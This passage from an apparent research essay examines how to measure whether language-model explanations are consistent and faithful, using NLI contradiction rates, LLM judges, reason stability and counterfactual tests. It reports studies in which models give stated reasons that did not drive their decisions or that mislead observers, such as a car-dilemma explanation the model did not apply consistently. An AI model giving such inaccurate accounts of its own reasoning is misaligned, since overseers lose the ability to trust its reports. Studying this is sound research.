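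The labels were also very unbalanced. The judge found entailment in more than 96% of the explanations from every model and dataset, and in nearly 98% on average, so a random sample of 150 would contain only about three cases with any other label. Kappa is unstable with so few. If the judge missed one of the three and got everything else right, kappa would fall from 1 to about 0.80. The result shows that the judge rarely raised false alarms, but it is weak evidence that the judge would find contradictions if there were more of them.

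Finally, the human labels came from a single author, so we can't tell whether 0.92 is close to the limit set by human disagreement. PRIMEAPE had two annotators for part of its sample, so we know how often people disagree on its task.

There is still a reasonable case for LLM judges. Metropolitansky and Larson's judge made fewer errors than their NLI model, but they tested only 80 claims, and in McCabe and colleagues' test on short answers the judge had no clear advantage. A researcher using a judge on explanations should probably draw a sample in which the judge has marked about half of the pairs as contradictions, and have two people label it without seeing the judge's answers. About 200 pairs are enough to estimate an agreement rate near 85% to within five points.

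### Pairs on which people disagree

All these comparisons treat the human label as the right answer, but some pairs of texts may not have a right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected many ratings for each of several hundred NLI pairs. People often remained divided, even with more ratings and more context around the sentences. This suggests that the disagreement was not only carelessness, which should average out as the number of ratings grows. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the uncertainty in an NLI model's probabilities did not reflect this disagreement.

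A model's contradiction probability doesn't measure the share of readers who would see a contradiction, so a threshold of 0.5 is not a majority vote. A pair that all readers judge the same way could score 0.6 because its wording is unusual, while a pair that divides readers evenly could score 0.95.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) describes ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of more than 3,000 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. The NLI models tested in the paper were almost perfect on pairs with high human agreement, but barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. Newer models may do better, but accuracy has little meaning on a pair for which 51 people choose one label and 49 choose another.

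This suggests that a threshold tested on clear cases may work badly on explanations, if more of them are open to interpretation. An alternative is to keep the division among readers in the score. If $q_{ij}$ is the share of readers who think that explanations $i$ and $j$ contradict each other, the contradiction rate becomes

$$R_q = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} q_{ij}.$$

Suppose 90% of readers see a contradiction in each of the pairs A-D and B-D, 30% in each of A-C and B-C, 10% in A-B, and none in C-D. Then $R_q$ is 2.5/6, or 42%, while a majority vote on each pair gives 33%. The difference comes from the pairs in which a minority of readers sees a conflict. These percentages must come from people because an NLI model's probabilities are not a reliable substitute.

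### Different labels, each with a good reason

Disagreement among annotators can also include mistakes, which a count of votes doesn't separate from legitimate readings. To tell them apart, *EVADE* (2025) has language models write explanations for the different labels that an NLI pair could have, and then judge which explanations are valid. A label without a valid explanation is probably an error, and if two labels each have one, both are defensible. The labels that survived this check were distributed more like those that people give.

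Explanations A and C of the refused loan, for example, could be labelled "neutral", because an applicant can have both a low income and a short credit history. They could also be labelled "contradiction", because a reader may take each one as the whole reason, and then they can't both be right. "Entailment" would be much harder to justify, since a low income doesn't suggest a short credit history.

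The contradiction rate depends heavily on how the explanations are read. If none of the four is read as a complete list of the problems, the rate is 33%, as before. If all four are read as complete, five of the six pairs are contradictions and the rate is 83%. Only C and D remain compatible, because both then give the credit history as the only problem.

Changing the threshold can't settle which of these readings is right. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 means the NLI model needs a higher score to assign a label, but it doesn't establish whether an explanation is meant to be complete. The researcher has to decide that in advance and, ideally, state it in the prompt that asks for the explanation. If the data already exist, it would be more honest to report both rates.

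### Contradictions that one more sentence removes

Even a contradiction that every reader sees may disappear when someone explains it. In A, the applicant's income is too low, and in D it is high enough. Suppose the bank's file shows that the applicant earns 40,000, and that the bank requires 30,000 for any loan and 50,000 for a loan of this size. The income is then high enough for a loan but too low for this one, so A and D can both be true. B and D are compatible for the same reason, and the contradiction rate falls from 33% to 0.

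In strict logic, adding information never makes two contradictory statements compatible. But NLI models learn a looser sense of contradiction that depends on what the reader assumes, and an added sentence can change those assumptions.

PRIMEAPE contains what seems to be a real example of this. An annotator preferred response A because it gave a richer and more detailed overview of a product's unique selling points. Gemini preferred response B because A mixed general benefits with actual selling points, which made its list less precise. The verdicts conflict, but the reasons are compatible because a longer list can also include points that don't belong.

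A higher threshold would not remove such contradictions. "Too low" and "high enough" are about as clear a contrast as an NLI model will receive, so the probability may well be above 0.95. A higher threshold would instead remove cases with unusual or indirect wording, some of which will be real contradictions.

It makes more sense to treat a high contradiction probability as a reason to look further. The researcher can add the relevant facts from the file to both texts and run the NLI model again, or ask the language model how both explanations can be true. The second option is risky because a language model can nearly always invent a fact that reconciles them, such as a second applicant or a rule that the bank doesn't have. A reconciliation should count only if the file supports it. When no file exists, it is best to record the pair as an apparent contradiction, separately from contradictions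 that someone has checked.

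## Whether compatible explanations give the same reason

An NLI model compares what two texts assert, but a person who asks for an explanation usually wants to know what decided the case. Even when every label is correct, the explanations may not identify what did. For example, "The credit history is too short" can be true of an applicant even if a longer history would not have changed the refusal.

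*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares people's labels for text and for images, defines two rationales as the same if they rely on the same underlying consideration, whatever their wording. This definition is closer to what the applicant wants. By it, explanations A (low income) and C (short credit history) give different reasons, although they count as agreeing in the contradiction rate.

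Mutual entailment and shared claims separate A from C, but they can't show whether both explanations are partly right or one is wrong. Suppose the applicant earns 20,000 and has eight months of credit history, while the bank's written policy requires 30,000 and two years. If failing either test leads to a refusal, A and C each give part of the true explanation. If the model's decisions depend only on income, C describes the applicant correctly but gives the wrong reason for the decision. The texts are the same in both cases, so the NLI labels are too.

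### The same evidence for opposite decisions

Explanations can also give the same reason for opposite conclusions. In an example from Zhao and Daumé's *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, GPT-4 had to explain first why a hotel review was genuine and then why it was fake. Both explanations cited the review's positive language. An NLI model that compared only this reason would find entailment in both directions, which is the best possible result under the strict rule. The two film recommendations that cite horror have the same problem.

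Adding the decision to each text would produce a contradiction, since a review can't be both genuine and fake. But the contradiction would come from the decisions, so any two explanations of opposite decisions would be labeled contradictory, even if they cited entirely different evidence.

People sometimes do this too. In 14 of 850 pairs of explanations in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an annotator relied on the same reason both times but chose different labels. In one pair, the annotator labelled a hypothesis neutral because the people could be in Colorado. In the other version of the task, the annotator labelled it a contradiction because there was no evidence that they were.

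Zhao and Daumé's solution is to compare each explanation with the decision instead of with another explanation. Let $q$ be the question and the review, $a$ the model's decision, $\neg a$ the opposite decision and $e$ the explanation. With $M$ for the probability that the model gives to a decision, the score is

$$C'(e) = \ln\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \ln\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}.$$

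The score is positive if the explanation makes the model more confident in its decision. A rise from 80% to 95% gives 2.944 − 1.386 = 1.558, and a fall from 80% to 60% gives −0.981. Zhao and Daumé count scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

Zhao and Daumé trained three models to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, then tested them on hotel and product reviews. The share of inconsistent explanations was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral. They conclude that these explanations are also unfaithful.

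That conclusion seems too strong, because a negative score shows that the explanation weakened the decision, not that it supported the opposite one. A model that is already 99% confident has little room to become more confident. If the explanation lowers its confidence to 95%, the score is −1.65, although the model still clearly favours its decision. The trained models were right on more than 90% of reviews, so they may often have been this confident.

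Zhao and Daumé provide better evidence that the score measures something useful. They sampled many explanations for each review and trained the models to prefer those with high scores. They then trained a student model to imitate the first model's decisions from 10 or 20 examples with explanations. The student's F1 score was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with the new explanations than with the old ones, so the new explanations seem to contain more information about how the first model decided.

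The method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. A researcher who has only the text could use an NLI model to recover the decision from the explanation, as Mikhailov and colleagues did, after deleting any words that state the decision. Otherwise "the review is fake because it is positive" would pass just because it includes the decision.

### A conflict over a different case

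Some explanations are inconsistent only in what they imply about other cases. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, but answers "no" when asked whether penguins can fly. An NLI model could detect this conflict if it received the second answer as a full sentence, "penguins cannot fly", since NLI labels allow for the common knowledge that penguins are birds. But someone has to ask about penguins first, since even ten identical explanations of the sparrow answer would not reveal the problem.

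Chen and colleagues therefore measure consistency by what an explanation predicts:

1. The model answers a question and explains the answer.
2. GPT-4 writes related questions.
3. A language model standing in for a human user works out which answers the explanation leads one to expect.
4. The original model answers the related questions. Consistency is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

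They used the same idea to train Llama-2 13B on related questions whose answers followed from the first explanation. Average consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets, the relative gain was 4.5%, although consistency fell from 73.9% to 72.3% on rephrased questions from one of them, BoolQ. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2023.

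One of their examples shows why comparing texts is not enough. The question was whether *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*. The explanation gave the same release years, 2014 and 2015, before and after training, so an NLI model would have labeled the two versions equivalent. But the explanation's consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model's answers to related questions changed.

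A high score can also overstate what the explanation contributes, because an observer may be able to guess the related answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having other language models predict each answer with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

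$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related cases about health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations were therefore informative on average, but about 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

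One of these misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An NLI model comparing the two explanations would detect the conflict only if the second one also mentioned active measures.

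How much explanations help seems to depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test on two Qwen models and found that their ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions of any of five other models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

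An explanation can also predict behaviour without being correct. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, giving several models the same chain of reasoning raised their agreement on medical calculations from 25% to 66%, but some of that agreement was on wrong answers. Mikhailov and colleagues found that most rationales for wrong verdicts coherently supported those verdicts.

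### Stable decisions with unstable reasons

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) measured how often a model's reasons change when its decision stays the same. Four language models judged whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text had at most 200 words, and justified each answer. Each model repeated every judgement 90 times at temperature 0, so the variation did not come from deliberate random sampling.

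To compare the justifications, a program extracted the main number, quoted words or central assertion from each. A sentence encoder turned these into vectors, and a clustering algorithm grouped vectors that were nearly identical. The stability of the reason is the share of runs in the largest group. If the count is 185 words in four of ten runs, 192 in three and 188 in three, the stability is 40%.

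The decisions were the same in more than 99% of runs on average, but the stability of the reasons ranged from 19% to 99%. Shergadwala describes several kinds of variation, which an NLI model would not treat alike:

| What changed between runs | Stability of the reason | Correct NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| The number of words, such as 185 or 192 | 19% and 30% in the two tasks | contradiction |
| The word cited as evidence of action-oriented writing, such as "transform" or "lead" | 35% | neutral |
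| Naming one required field, or stating that all required fields are present | 72% | entailment in one direction |

Only the word counts would raise the contradiction rate. Both numbers are below 200, so they support the same decision, but at least one of them must be wrong. "Transform" and "lead" can both appear in the text. Mutual entailment would count them as different, though a reader could reasonably say that both justifications rely on the same consideration, the use of active verbs. (The third row is Shergadwala's suggested explanation for the 72%, which the study did not test.)

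The low scores may partly reflect differences in wording. Shergadwala chose a very strict limit for the clusters because the encoder gave similar vectors to numbers such as 155 and 156. The same limit could put two paraphrases of "the tone is encouraging" in different clusters. An NLI model would recognise paraphrases better, so running one on the same justifications would be useful. The scores also depend on the number of runs. In the first task, the stability for word counts was 33% with five runs and 19% with ninety, partly because one run out of five is already 20%.

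### Fixed names for the reasons

Another way to remove differences in wording is to give the model a list of possible reasons. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had language models match clients with financial advisers and rate the risk of prompts. The models also had to name the three factors that most influenced each decision. In a preliminary test, Pawar and colleagues asked the same question again and measured the share of the three positions in which the text had changed:

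| Task | Free wording | Names from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a financial adviser | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Rating the risk of a prompt | 0.858 | 0.240 |

When the models worded their factors freely, a paraphrase counted as a change, so much of the apparent instability was probably not a change of reason. The fixed list also gave the models fewer options, and the test doesn't separate this effect from the effect of removing paraphrases. Running an NLI model on the freely worded factors would help, because it could match paraphrases without restricting the models' choices. The remaining instability of about 0.24 can include changes of order, since swapping the first two factors changes two of the three positions.

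For the refused loan, a list of reasons might contain income, employment, credit history and debts. Comparing two explanations would then need no NLI model. But the list would exclude any reason that the bank hadn't thought of, and the entry "income" would not show whether the income was too low or high enough.

Pawar and colleagues used the fixed names to make the factors easier to test. They warn that a repeatable explanation is not evidence that the named factors drove the decision. *Stability* means the explanation stays the same when someone asks again, while *faithfulness* means it accurately describes what the decision depended on.

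### Stable reasons that had no effect

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) measured stability and faithfulness separately for six language models on 150 medical exam questions. For stability, they asked each question ten times and averaged the similarity of the explanations' sentence vectors. For faithfulness, they had each model cite five clinical concepts, removed each concept from the question in turn, and checked whether the answer changed.

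In one example, the question describes a newborn with facial abnormalities and a heart defect. The model cited both. Removing the facial abnormalities left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it. Three of the five cited concepts passed this test, so the explanation scored 0.60. The average over all models and questions was only 0.233.

The two measures ranked the models differently. MiniMax had very stable explanations (0.88 out of 1), but only 13% of its cited concepts affected the answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the least stable explanations (0.66) and the highest share of cited concepts that affected the answer (33%). Six models are too few to establish a general relationship. Across 900 model-question pairs, Bolla and colleagues report a correlation of −0.466 between faithfulness and the consistency of the *answers*, not the stability of the explanations.

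Even that correlation may be partly an artefact. A model that often changes its answer at random will also change it when a concept is removed, even if the concept didn't matter. OpenBioLLM's answer consistency was 73%, so about a quarter of its runs differed from its usual answer, and 28% of its cited concepts passed the removal test. Some may have passed by chance, since Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they removed nothing and asked again under the same conditions.

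The test can also miss real reasons. If low income and a short credit history are each enough for a refusal, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so both appear irrelevant. Pawar and colleagues address this by testing two properties. A factor is *necessary* to the extent that changing it alone changes the decision, and *sufficient* to the extent that keeping it while hiding the others preserves the decision. Low income and a short credit history are each sufficient here, but not necessary.

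For the choice of an adviser, at least one factor the model didn't cite scored higher than the weakest one it did in about 58% of cases, on both the necessity and sufficiency tests. For risky prompts, the figures were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. Chance probably inflates the 58% figure, because the comparison is between the highest-scoring of up to 15 uncited factors and the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, and each score comes from only three trials. The cited factors were informative, but they were not reliably the three most important.

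Stability and faithfulness conflict most clearly when a model's decision changes but its explanation doesn't. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that interprets Jordan's staying late at work as generous. If adding the word "secretly" makes the model choose a different interpretation, a faithful explanation should mention that word. If the model instead repeats that Jordan is a generous colleague, its two explanations agree, but their agreement is a sign that the second one is unfaithful.

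It is harder to establish that an explanation draws on the model's own decision process at all. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a separate system given only the decision might write equally plausible reasons. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison between a model's explanations and those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions, but does not show that any particular explanation is faithful.

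### NLI as a first screen

A defender of NLI scores could reply that they should serve only as a first screen for contradictions, one that takes little compute, and that other methods can establish what decided the case. Some researchers do use NLI in this limited way. Shukla and colleagues, for example, make it only one part of their score.

The reply is reasonable for the contradiction rate. A contradiction between two explanations of one decision deserves a closer look, and an NLI model can find candidates among thousands of pairs. But such a screen is useful only for the pairs it flags, and it would pass A and C, the two explanations of the hotel review and the repeated claim about Jordan.

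The reply is weaker for scores that reward agreement. Such scores would rank a model that always repeats the same irrelevant reason above one that names different real reasons on different occasions. A bank that used them to choose between models might select the less faithful one. Calling the score a first screen doesn't prevent this if the bank never runs a second test.

The second test can be simple when the explanation names something specific. When a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate is a missing fact, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) adds that fact and asks the model to choose again. It also repeats the original question unchanged, to check whether the choice is stable, and adds the same fact to a candidate that the model never mentioned.

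The bank could rerun the refused loan application as submitted, then with a higher income, with a longer credit history, and with both. If the higher income is the only change needed to reverse the refusal, A gives the deciding reason and C does not. If both changes are needed, either problem was enough for a refusal, so A and C are both right. If the model still refuses the loan with both changes, neither explanation gives the whole reason, even if they agree.
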